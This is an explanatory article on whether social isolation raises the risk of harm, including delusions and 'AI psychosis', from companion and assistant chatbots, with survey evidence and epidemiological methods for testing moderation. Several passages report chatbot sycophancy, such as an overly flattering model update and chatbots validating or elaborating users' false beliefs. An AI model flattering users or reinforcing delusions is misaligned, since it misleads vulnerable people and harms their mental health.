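# Social isolation and the risk of harm from companion and assistant chatbots

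## Isolation, loneliness, psychosis and chatbots used for company

Social isolation is a suspected risk factor for harm from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika. The harms that researchers study include emotional dependence, worsening loneliness and, at the severe end, psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality. A Danish psychiatrist suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions, and in 2025 journalists and clinicians began to describe people who had developed delusions during long periods of heavy use. Isolated people might be at greater risk because a chatbot answers at any hour and usually agrees with its user, and someone who meets few people has fewer chances to hear a different opinion. Epidemiologists had linked isolation to psychosis long before chatbots existed, which makes the idea somewhat plausible, but researchers have only begun to test it directly.

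### Isolation, loneliness and social support

Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact with other people, which an outsider could in principle count. Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and only the person concerned can report it. A retired man who lives alone, speaks to his sister on Sundays and likes it that way is isolated but not lonely. A student who eats with her six housemates most nights may still be lonely because she feels that none of them knows her. Low social support, which is distinct from both, means having nobody to turn to for help, advice or comfort. The retired man may have good support if his sister would come at once when he fell ill.

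Researchers usually measure isolation with scales of network size. A common one is the Lubben Social Network Scale, which James Lubben designed for older people. In its six-question version, respondents report how many relatives, and separately how many friends, they see or hear from at least once a month, could talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), and a total below 12 out of 30 counts as isolation. Four of the six questions concern confidants and helpers, so the scale partly measures support as well. Studies that rely on census or health records often have to use cruder indicators, such as living alone or being unmarried.

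The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 items, but large surveys tend to use a three-question version that asks how often respondents lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Readers can easily misinterpret the last question, which measures a feeling rather than an amount of contact. Other surveys, including those of the UK's Office for National Statistics, ask a single direct question, "How often do you feel lonely?" This is quick and clear, but people who are ashamed of being lonely may not admit to it. Separate questionnaires measure support by asking respondents to rate how far they can count on family, friends or a partner.

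With chatbots, the choice between measuring loneliness and measuring isolation matters more than usual, because talking to one can change one score without changing the other. Someone who talks to Replika every evening may feel less left out, and so score better on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, while seeing as many people as before. Similarly, a study that recruits lonely people has not necessarily recruited isolated ones.

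### Psychosis and its milder forms

Psychosis is a cluster of symptoms, not a single disease. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Time magazine that its components are disordered thinking, hallucinations and delusions (Hart, 2025, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*). A hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside source, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Engineers also call a chatbot's false statements hallucinations, but that meaning is unrelated. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, describes delusions as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*).

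A psychotic disorder is diagnosed when psychotic symptoms are central and last long enough, or do enough damage, to meet set criteria. A diagnosis of schizophrenia requires signs of disturbance for at least six months. Delusional disorder is diagnosed after at least a month of delusions, though the person may otherwise manage work and daily life quite well. Psychosis also occurs in bipolar disorder, in severe depression and after taking certain drugs.

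Psychotic experiences are much more common and much milder than psychotic disorders. A person might hear their name called when nobody is there, or feel for an afternoon that strangers on the bus are talking about them. In the World Health Organization's World Mental Health Surveys of some 31,000 adults in 18 countries, 5.8% reported ever having a hallucination or delusion-like experience. Most of these people never develop a psychotic disorder.

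Many psychiatrists think of psychosis as a continuum of increasing conviction, frequency, distress and disruption. Suppose a chatbot gives someone an answer that seems oddly personal. At the mild end, the user briefly wonders whether it was a private message, then dismisses the idea. Further along, the user half believes it for a week and loses sleep. At the far end, the user is certain that the chatbot has chosen them for a mission, and leaves a job to pursue it. An expert interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* equates full psychosis with complete conviction in a delusion, and says that doctors can treat this state but not reverse it. Follow-up studies are more hopeful, finding that a substantial minority of patients recover.

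First-episode psychosis is the first time a person has a psychotic illness. Mental health services usually date it from the patient's first contact with them, which can come months after the symptoms began. This delay makes it harder to tell whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first.

### Companion and assistant chatbots

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is one built or used as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 companion platforms and found products designed for emotionally meaningful engagement, often highly personalised. An assistant chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose system that companies market for information, writing and other tasks. The two kinds are becoming harder to tell apart. Both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like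 conversation, as Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, points out in *Talking to machines*.

People also use general-purpose systems for company, not just products designed for it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, at the start of a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of those who reported such use, 68% had used a general-purpose system this way and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body where several of the researchers work, gives the basis for these two percentages in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which also notes that respondents could pick several products. So about 22% of all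 the adults surveyed had used a general-purpose system for company or support, and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated companion.

Even people who say they have an AI companion usually mean a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 American and British adults who use AI socially. When asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a dedicated app. The sample was not representative of the public.

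People who use chatbots for company often did not set out to find it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes emotional support as a by-product of ordinary tasks. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) gives an invented example in which a pupil finishes a maths problem with a chatbot's help, then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, only 8% had ever used a companion, while 78% had used an assistant, and half of those assistant users had done so for some personal or social reason. Some of these reasons were practical, such as getting advice about physical health, so the figure covers more than companionship. Still, research confined to companion apps would miss most of the people who use chatbots for company.

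Newer British surveys confirm that such use is common, but their estimates differ. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed adults through an online panel for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, reported on adults in April 2026 in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* and on children in November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*.

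| Survey | Fieldwork | People surveyed | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, April 2026 | September to November 2025 | 7,533 adults aged 16 and over | 12% of AI users, for "conversational purposes" (about 6% of all adults) |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 adults | 31% of weekly users, for personal and emotional support at least occasionally (about 21% of the whole sample) |
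| Ofcom, November 2026 | August and September 2026 | 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents | 9% of child users, for company or someone to talk to |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the survey questions are worded. A woman who asks ChatGPT how to get through a divorce is seeking emotional support, but she might not describe this as using AI for conversation. The samples differ too. Of the people Enock and Margetts recruited, 92.7% had used a chatbot at least once, whereas Ofcom, which combined online panels with face-to-face interviews, found that 54% of adults use AI tools. Online panels probably overrepresent keen users, so their percentages are likely to be too high for the country as a whole. Chatbot use is also growing. By the autumn of 2026, 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to later Ofcom research reported in Telecompaper's *Young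 people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

Estimates vary more widely when surveys ask about "companions". Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of adults had ever used an AI companion, and nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. *Me, myself and AI* (2025), from the British think tank Autonomy, put the figure at four in five among people aged 18 to 24. The difference in age cannot plausibly explain the whole gap, and many of the young respondents may have counted ordinary assistants as companions.

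American figures are broadly similar. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites national surveys in which 16% of adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional. The share of conversations can be much lower than the share of people because someone who asks for comfort once a month and for help with spreadsheets every day has few emotional conversations relative to their total.

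Enock and Margetts found that among weekly users, the odds of seeking emotional support fell by about a quarter with each decade of age. Men were less likely than others to seek it and more likely to role-play with a character. The survey recorded age, education and employment but not how many friends or relatives a person saw, so it cannot show whether isolated people are over-represented.

Clinicians worry about sycophancy, the tendency of both companion and assistant chatbots to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises largely because developers train their models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer agreement.

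### From Østergaard's hypothesis to "AI psychosis"

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in a Schizophrenia Bulletin editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis. Østergaard argued that chatting with one feels so much like corresponding with a real person that it is easy to believe someone is there, even though the user knows otherwise. This conflict might feed delusions, and the difficulty of understanding how the systems work would leave plenty of room for suspicion. The editorial was conjecture, and it illustrated such delusions with imagined examples rather than patient cases.

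In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering. In the following months, newspapers and magazines published stories of users who believed that they had awakened a conscious machine or received a spiritual mission. By August, Hart had listed lost jobs, broken relationships, involuntary psychiatric holds and arrests among the consequences that users attributed to their breakdowns. Hart also reported that there was a support group for those affected. OpenAI acknowledged that its model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Østergaard returned to the subject that month after hearing from users, worried relatives and journalists whose stories resembled the 2023 examples. This evidence was still anecdotal, and in a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) republished, Vaile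 Wright of the American Psychological Association said that researchers lacked the empirical evidence to understand what was happening.

By then the phrase "AI psychosis" had spread online. It is not a diagnosis, and specialists object to it. MacCabe thinks "psychosis" may be the wrong word because the reported cases consist mainly of delusions, without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that usually accompany them. Tong and colleagues agree that hallucinations are uncommon but see more resemblance to schizophrenia, citing bizarre beliefs, social withdrawal and drastic changes in behaviour. But their cases come largely from press reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a dramatic breakdown than a quiet one.

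A second objection is that the phenomenon may not be new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long included the technology of their day in their delusions, such as by finding personal messages in radio and television broadcasts. On this view, the chatbot changes the content of the delusion, but the illness would have developed anyway. Carlbring and Andersson also concede that chatbots differ from television in an important way, because a chatbot can respond to a user's false belief and help to elaborate it.

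A more serious problem with the label is that it implies a cause. Tong and colleagues distinguish several situations that a press report could easily confuse. A person may have a psychotic illness that merely takes AI as its theme, or stress connected with AI may set off psychosis in someone vulnerable. A chatbot may reinforce an eccentric conviction that never amounts to psychosis. Or the patient may have a mood disorder, such as mania, with delusions about AI. Removing the chatbot would have prevented the harm in only some of these cases. Tong and colleagues still prefer the term "AI-induced psychosis", though they insist that they do not mean "induced" causally. But doctors use the word causally when they speak of drug-induced psychosis, so it is likely to be read that way here too. "AI-associated psychosis" is safer because it covers psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy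 chatbot use and leaves the cause open.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Hart that a chatbot was unlikely to induce psychosis in a person with no genetic, social or other risk factors. If he is right, the danger depends on the user as well as on the chatbot's behavior, and isolation is an obvious candidate for a social risk factor. Many of the published stories describe people who had withdrawn from friends and family, but this doesn't show that isolation raised their risk, because withdrawal can come before heavy use, result from it, or be an early symptom of the illness itself. To find out whether the same chatbot use does more harm to isolated people, researchers would have to compare people who use chatbots in the same way but differ in how much human contact they have.

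## What it means for isolation to moderate harm

Such a comparison would test whether isolation is a moderator, meaning a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an exposure's effect. Here, the exposure is chatbot use and the effect is any harm it causes. But isolation can also be a reason for using a chatbot, a confounder, a step between use and harm, or the harm itself. In all of these cases, researchers could find that heavy users are more isolated and have worse well-being than other people, so they can rarely tell the cases apart with a survey taken on a single day.

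### Five roles for isolation

Epidemiologists often diagram their assumptions by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. If isolation is only a reason for use, an arrow runs from isolation to chatbot use, and isolation has no other route to harm. A widower might talk to ChatGPT in the evenings because the house is empty, yet be no more likely to come to harm than a married man who talks to it just as much. Surveys that measure isolation first and use later can detect this role. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in chatbot use. Feeling less connected is closer to loneliness than to isolation, so people who merely see few others may behave differently.

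A confounder affects both chatbot use and harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly risk of psychosis is 40 per 100,000 for isolated people and 20 for everyone else, whether or not they use chatbots. If half of heavy chatbot users are isolated but only a tenth of other people are, the risk will be 30 among heavy users and 22 among the rest, even though chatbots have harmed nobody. Comparing heavy users with others at the same level of isolation would make the gap disappear. Data on people who do not use chatbots also help, because if isolated non-users are at higher risk than other non-users, isolation must contribute to harm in some way that does not involve chatbots.

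Early psychosis complicates this, since it can make a person both withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot. Drug safety researchers face a similar problem, called protopathic bias, when the first symptoms of a disease lead patients to take the drug suspected of causing it. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* warns that statistical adjustment does not remove this bias. One remedy is to study only people who took the drug for reasons unrelated to early symptoms. For chatbots, these might be people who started using one because their employer introduced it.

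If isolation is a mediator, chatbot use causes isolation, which in turn causes harm. This is the displacement hypothesis, in which evenings with a chatbot replace evenings with friends and the loss of friends causes the harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) tested a version of this among Character.AI users, asking whether less human interaction partly explained the association between sustained use and lower well-being. To establish a mediator, researchers need to measure contact after use begins and before the harm appears. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot can establish that use causes isolation, but not that isolation causes harm. Nobody has randomised the loss of contact, so a bout of depression that made people both withdraw and feel worse could be mistaken for an effect of isolation.

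Isolation can also be the outcome, in which case the lost contact is itself the harm. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which chatbot users ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A randomised experiment can show that chatbot use causes isolation by measuring social contact, without tracking whether anyone later falls ill.

If isolation is a moderator, it changes the effect of chatbot use on harm. Standard causal diagrams have no symbol for this; they draw arrows from both use and isolation to harm without showing how the two effects combine. To detect moderation, researchers have to estimate the effect of use separately among isolated people and others, and they should measure isolation before use begins.

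Isolation may well play several of these roles at once. Someone with few friends may take up a chatbot for company, see even less of those friends, and then be more easily harmed by further use. Researchers should usually adjust for isolation that came before use, because it may be a confounder, but adjusting for isolation that use has caused would hide part of the harm. Kraemer and colleagues' *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* distinguishes these roles by the order of the factors in time, the correlation between them and a test for interaction. It requires a moderator to be uncorrelated with the exposure, here chatbot use. If isolated people use chatbots more, only a randomised trial is likely to meet that condition.

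### The product term

Researchers usually test for moderation by adding a product term to a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several measurements. Let Y be a person's score for distress, X the hours a day they use a chatbot, and M their isolation, coded 1 for isolated people and 0 for everyone else:

Y = a + bX + cM + dXM

Each extra hour of use adds b + dM to the predicted score. If b is 2 and d is 3, an hour adds 2 points for people who are not isolated (M = 0) and 5 for people who are (M = 1). If d is zero, isolation does not moderate the effect of use on this scale, however much distress isolation causes by itself, which c measures.

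The meaning of b and the sign of d depend on how researchers code isolation. Many use a network-size score on which higher numbers mean more friends and relatives. With this score, d will be negative if isolation makes chatbots more harmful, because the effect shrinks as the network grows. Readers can easily mistake b for the average effect, but it is the effect for someone who scores zero, with no friends or relatives.

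Grouping the equation's terms the other way gives c + dX as the effect of isolation at a given level of use. The same d appears in both versions, so "isolation makes chatbot use more harmful" and "chatbot use makes isolation more harmful" are the same statistical finding. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), another study of Character.AI users, reported its result in the second form. People with smaller networks had lower well-being, and the study found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed that association. A reader checking whether isolation moderates the effect of companionship use could overlook this result, although it concerns the same coefficient.

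The two versions do imply different actions. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a trial that randomly assigns homeless adults to a housing programme and finds that it prevents more hospital stays among those with jobs. The organisers could reasonably offer the programme to employed people first. But they could not conclude that the programme would work better for unemployed people if they found jobs, because employment may only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a trial that randomised chatbot use could show that it harms isolated people more, and therefore whom to protect. It would not show whether more human contact would make them safer, because the difference might be due to depression or poverty rather than isolation itself. VanderWeele and Knol call a difference in effect between groups effect heterogeneity. To show causal interaction, in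 which changing the second factor would change the effect of the first, researchers must control for the confounders of both factors.

### Ratios, differences and the excess risk

For a yes-or-no outcome such as developing psychosis, whether isolation moderates harm also depends on whether researchers compare risks by dividing or subtracting them. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that no confounding remains.

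| Yearly cases per 100,000 people | Not a heavy user | Heavy user | Ratio for heavy use | Extra cases with heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not isolated | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Isolated | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 20 |

Isolation does not moderate the effect of heavy use on the ratio scale, because heavy use multiplies the risk by 1.5 in both groups. It does on the difference scale, where heavy use adds 20 cases per 100,000 among isolated people and 10 among people who are not isolated. The interaction is the difference between these two figures, 20 − 10 = 10 cases per 100,000. Calculating the effect of isolation instead gives the same interaction, since isolation adds 30 cases per 100,000 among heavy users and 20 among everyone else.

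Many studies publish only ratios, but researchers can still recover the direction of the interaction from the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI, a measure associated with the American epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. It compares each group with the people who have neither risk factor. Here the ratios are 60/20 = 3 for both factors together, 40/20 = 2 for isolation alone and 30/20 = 1.5 for heavy use alone, so

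RERI = 3 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5

A RERI above zero means that the two factors together add more cases than the sum of what each adds alone. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains that multiplying the RERI by the background risk converts it into cases. For example, a RERI of 0.5 and a background risk of 20 per 100,000 give 10 extra cases per 100,000. The size of the RERI can mislead if it is reported without the background risk. If the background risk were 10 per 100,000, the same 10 extra cases would give a RERI of 1, which is twice as high.

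Public health usually needs the difference scale because it aims to prevent cases. In the invented example, persuading 100,000 heavy users to cut down would prevent up to 20 cases a year if they were isolated and 10 if they were not. The ratio is 1.5 in both groups, so it doesn't show this difference. VanderWeele and Knol give a real example in which the group with the higher ratio has fewer preventable cases. Asbestos multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and by only 4.7 in smokers. But smokers started from a much higher risk, so asbestos caused about 355 extra cancers per 10,000 smokers, compared with 56 per 10,000 non-smokers, and removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

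Researchers nevertheless tend to report ratios, partly because logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them automatically. For an outcome as rare as psychosis, the regression's product term measures departure from a constant ratio. With the table's figures, that term would be almost zero, and an author might mistakenly conclude that isolation made no difference. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, most of which had assessed interaction in some way, but only one of which reported it on the difference scale.

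Ratios may be more useful than differences for predicting effects in other populations, because some surveys of clinical trials suggest that ratios vary less from one population to another. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, and point out that if two factors each affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. "Isolation moderates the harm" therefore means little unless the scale is given. The exception is an effect that reverses direction. If chatbots protected isolated people and harmed everyone else, both ratios and differences would show it. The public-health argument for differences is weaker for loneliness scores, because there are no cases to count.

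A positive RERI also doesn't show how isolation and chatbots work together. Suppose that isolation doubles the chance that a strange belief takes hold, and that heavy chatbot use makes such a belief 1.5 times as likely to harden into a delusion. Neither changes what the other does, but their effects still multiply, so the risk for isolated heavy users is 20 × 2 × 1.5 = 60. These results match the table exactly, including the RERI of 0.5.

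In 1976 Rothman described diseases as the result of sets of component causes, each sufficient to produce the disease once complete. His work suggests a more concrete question, which is whether some people would develop psychosis if they were both isolated and heavy users, but not if they were only one or the other. If we assume that neither factor ever protects anyone, a RERI above zero proves that such people exist. That assumption is reasonable for smoking and lung cancer but doubtful for chatbots, which may well protect some people from harm. VanderWeele and Knol show that without it, RERI must be greater than 1 to prove the same thing.

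### Why interactions need large samples

Detecting that an effect differs between two groups takes far more people than detecting the effect itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman shows the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an experiment has N people, half of them isolated, and half of each group is assigned to use a chatbot. Researchers estimate the average effect by comparing everyone assigned a chatbot with everyone else. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of individual scores. To estimate the interaction, they subtract one group's effect from the other's. Each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, and the uncertainty in both carries into the difference, so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N.

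Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. Gelman takes as typical an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, which gives an average of 20 and a difference of 10. The interaction is then half the size of the average effect, and its standard error is twice as large. Because standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the study needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction. That number depends on the assumed effects. If they were 30 and 10, the study would need four times as many people, and if chatbots harmed only isolated people, detecting the interaction would take the same sample size as detecting the average effect.

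Gelman's formula implies that the required sample nearly triples if one participant in ten is isolated rather than one in two. Rare outcomes require even larger samples. With the risks in the table and four groups of equal size, researchers would have to follow about 520,000 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of heavy use. They would need about 4.7 million to have the same chance of detecting the 10 cases due to interaction.

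Studies that are too small also produce misleading positive results. Under Gelman's assumptions, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does detect the interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only large overestimates reach statistical significance. A second study of the same size will probably find no significant interaction.

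Testing many subgroups makes false findings more likely. A team that checks whether a chatbot's effect varies with isolation, age, sex, attachment style and sixteen other traits should expect about one of the twenty tests to be significant by chance alone. Another common mistake, described by the research methods blog Data Colada, is to infer an interaction because the effect is significant in one group but not in the other. If chatbot use raised distress by 5 points in isolated people and 3 points in others, each with a standard error of 2, only the first effect would be significant. But the difference between them would be 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is well within chance.

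Subgroup claims have long had a poor record in medicine. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 117 such claims from the abstracts of randomised trials and found that the trials' own data supported only 46. Other researchers had tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none of the attempts found a significant interaction. In heart failure, a trial of amlodipine seemed to show that the drug prolonged life in patients without coronary artery disease, but a second trial in such patients found no benefit. *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* uses these trials to illustrate that subgroup differences rarely replicate when the treatment had no overall effect.

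Isolation is a more plausible moderator than most because clinicians had reasons to suspect it before anyone collected the data. Publishing the prediction in advance would help to show that a positive result didn't come from testing many subgroups until one showed an effect. It wouldn't strengthen a small study that found no interaction, which would remain weak evidence that isolation doesn't increase the risk of harm.

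### Selection among current users

Many chatbot studies recruit people who already use the product, so they miss anyone who tried it, came to harm and stopped. Epidemiologists call this prevalent user bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hormone replacement therapy. A large observational study compared women already taking hormones with women who were not, and suggested that the treatment protected against heart disease. A later randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Other researchers reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who had just started treatment with women who had not, and found a similar increase. Women vulnerable to the treatment had tended to drop out of the user group before the original comparison began.

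The same process could make isolation seem to moderate harm when it doesn't, or hide a real moderating effect. Suppose that a chatbot harms 50 of every 1,000 new heavy users, whether or not they are isolated, and that this harm has no other cause. Among users with company, friends and relatives persuade 30 of the 50 harmed to stop using the chatbot, while only 10 of the 50 harmed isolated users stop. A survey of the remaining users would find the harm in 20 of 970 people with company (2.1%) and 40 of 990 isolated people (4.0%). Isolation would seem to nearly double the risk of harm, when in fact it only made harmed users more likely to remain in the sample. But if isolated people became so ill that they went into hospital and stopped using the chatbot, the survey could miss a real difference.

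Restricting a study to heavy users can also create associations between their reasons for use. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students who are good at academic work, sport or both. Among those admitted, the weaker scholars tend to be the better athletes, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants. If people become heavy chatbot users either because they are isolated or because they are in distress, heavy users with plenty of friends will similarly be unusually distressed. Isolated users will look healthier by comparison, and isolation may even seem protective. This is called collider bias because two causal arrows collide at the variable that determines who enters the study. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) proves that the bias vanishes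 when the two factors' effects on the chance of selection multiply, for example if isolation doubles the chance of heavy use among both distressed and contented people.

Hansford and colleagues recommend enrolling people as they start a treatment, after a period without it. For chatbots, researchers would measure isolation before use begins and keep following those who quit. New users are becoming scarce as chatbot use spreads, but many people who use a chatbot for work have not yet used one for company, and researchers could enrol them when they start. Randomly assigning existing users to more or less chatbot time would remove confounding, but the trial would still leave out people whose earlier use had led them to quit. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collider scope* that dropout during a study can cause similar distortions. Isolated participants may be especially hard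 to trace because researchers have no friend or relative to ask.

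## Isolation among the social causes of psychosis

Psychosis is far more common in some places and groups than in others, which is the main reason epidemiologists suspect that social conditions help cause it. Isolation may be one of these conditions, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of poverty, migration or a difficult childhood, which often accompany it. Early psychosis can also make people withdraw.

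Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study*, counted first episodes of psychosis among adults aged 18 to 64 in 17 areas of England, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Brazil. They found 2,774 patients in 12.9 million person-years (one person-year is one resident observed for one year). The incidence was 21.4 per 100,000 a year (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 23.4), or about one new patient a year for every 4,700 adults. After adjusting for differences between areas in age, sex and ethnic minority mix, they still found that incidence varied almost eightfold, from 6.0 per 100,000 in Santiago de Compostela in Spain to 46.1 in Paris.

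Rates were highest between the ages of 18 and 24, at 61.0 for men and 27.0 for women, and women had a small second peak in their early fifties. Ethnic minorities had 1.59 times the incidence of the majority population (1.46 to 1.72).

The share of people living alone did not clearly predict an area's incidence of psychosis once Jongsma and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, minority status and home ownership. Before adjustment, incidence was 1.68 times as high (1.24 to 2.27) for every 10% increase in the share of single-person households. After adjustment, the ratio was 1.06 (0.78 to 1.43), which is compatible with no association. Home ownership still predicted incidence, which was about a quarter lower for every 10% increase in ownership. Ownership may be a marker of wealth or of settled neighbourhoods, and it may also partly reflect geography, since incidence was low in southern Europe,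 where people are more likely to own their homes and live with relatives. Figures for whole areas can't show who within them fell ill. A district full of single-person flats could have a high rate even if most of its patients lived with their parents.

These rates also leave out people who never reached mental health services. At the Brazilian site, researchers found 279 of the 565 patients only by searching for cases they had missed. Isolated people may be especially easy to miss because they have nobody to call a doctor for them. If so, the published rates understate their risk.

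### Migration and minority status

Migrants usually leave friends and relatives behind, so if isolation causes psychosis, they should have high rates. They do in Europe. *Migration and psychosis* (Selten, van der Ven and Termorshuizen, 2019) pooled 49 articles on migrants and their children. These groups had 2.13 times the rest of the population's risk of non-affective psychosis (1.99 to 2.27), which includes schizophrenia but not psychosis in mania or depression. In Europe, the ratio was 2.94 for families from outside the continent and 1.88 for those who had moved within it. It was highest, at 4.19 (3.42 to 5.14), for people of Caribbean or sub-Saharan African origin. In Israel and Canada it was about 1.2, and the data were compatible with no difference.

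Some of this excess comes from publication bias, because journals are more likely to print small studies with striking results. When Selten and colleagues dropped the least precise studies and one extreme result, the ratio for all psychotic disorders fell from 2.10 to 1.92. Poverty explains another part. In eight studies that reported results with and without adjustment for socioeconomic status, the adjustment reduced the ratio from 1.72 to 1.56. Most researchers had recorded socioeconomic status when patients first sought treatment, by which time patients might already have lost their jobs because of the illness, so the adjustment could have removed too much.

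The loss of old friends is probably not the main cause, because the risk does not appear to be highest among people who have recently migrated. Within the same studies, Selten and colleagues found no significant difference between migrants and their locally born children. *Risk of psychosis among migrants to the Netherlands by time since arrival* (Termorshuizen and Selten, 2023) compared 1.28 million immigrants with 2.5 million people born in the country. In their year of arrival, immigrants started antipsychotic medication at 0.22 times the rate of the Dutch-born, but after ten or more years the ratio was 1.39. The first figure is probably too low, since newcomers may not know how to find a doctor and healthy people are more likely to migrate. Still, the rise suggests that life in the new country matters more than the initial separation. Disrupted friendships may matter at some ages, however,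 as *Age-at-migration, ethnicity and psychosis risk* found the highest odds of psychosis among people who had migrated in adolescence.

The neighbourhood matters as well. Boydell and colleagues (2001) compared wards in south London and found that the incidence of schizophrenia among non-white residents was 2.4 times that of white residents in the third of wards with the largest minority populations, and 4.4 times in the third with the smallest. A study in The Hague found a similar pattern. This ethnic density effect is some of the best indirect evidence that isolation contributes to psychosis, because the studies compare people from the same minorities within the same city. Having more neighbours of one's own background could provide company and practical help, but it could also reduce exposure to racism. People who are becoming ill may also move away from their community.

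In a later EU-GEI study, *Social disadvantage, linguistic distance, ethnic minority status and first-episode psychosis*, Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues (2021) measured two markers of exclusion in individuals, social disadvantage and how far a person's first language differed from that of the majority. After they adjusted for both, several minority groups no longer had clearly higher odds of psychosis than the white majority. Language had the stronger effect among migrants, and disadvantage among later generations. Someone who speaks the local language poorly may have trouble making friends, but also finding work or being taken seriously by officials, so this result is as compatible with exclusion as with isolation.

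### City upbringing, childhood adversity and disadvantage

City life is another long-suspected cause. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Vassos and colleagues estimated that the risk of schizophrenia was 2.37 times as high in the most urban environments as in the most rural (2.01 to 2.81). Danish research found that risk rose with the number of childhood years people had spent in cities. Yet population density did not predict incidence in the EU-GEI study, and a 2018 study of 42 low- and middle-income countries found no association between city living and psychosis. The cause may therefore be something that accompanies city life in northern Europe, rather than city life itself. *Urbanicity and psychotic disorders* (2023), a review, cites research on several possible causes, including air pollution, cannabis, infections, lack of green space and social fragmentation (weak ties among neighbours who move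 often).

Childhood adversity has a similarly strong association with psychosis. Varese and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of abuse, neglect, bullying and the loss of a parent, and estimated an odds ratio of 2.78 (2.34 to 3.31). Because psychosis is rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks. Such adversity can also leave people with fewer friends as adults, so it may confound any link between adult isolation and psychosis.

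The British ÆSOP study (Aetiology and Ethnicity in Schizophrenia and Other Psychoses) looked at adult circumstances in more detail, comparing people with a first episode of psychosis in London and Nottingham with healthy residents of the same areas. Morgan, Kirkbride and colleagues (2008) found in *Cumulative social disadvantage, ethnicity and first-episode psychosis* that patients were more isolated and disadvantaged on every indicator. Their odds of living alone were about three times those of the comparison group, and their odds of being unemployed were about four times as high. The odds of psychosis rose steadily with the number of disadvantages. The pattern was similar among White British and Black Caribbean participants, but the disadvantages were more common among Black Caribbean participants, which may help to explain their higher rates of psychosis.

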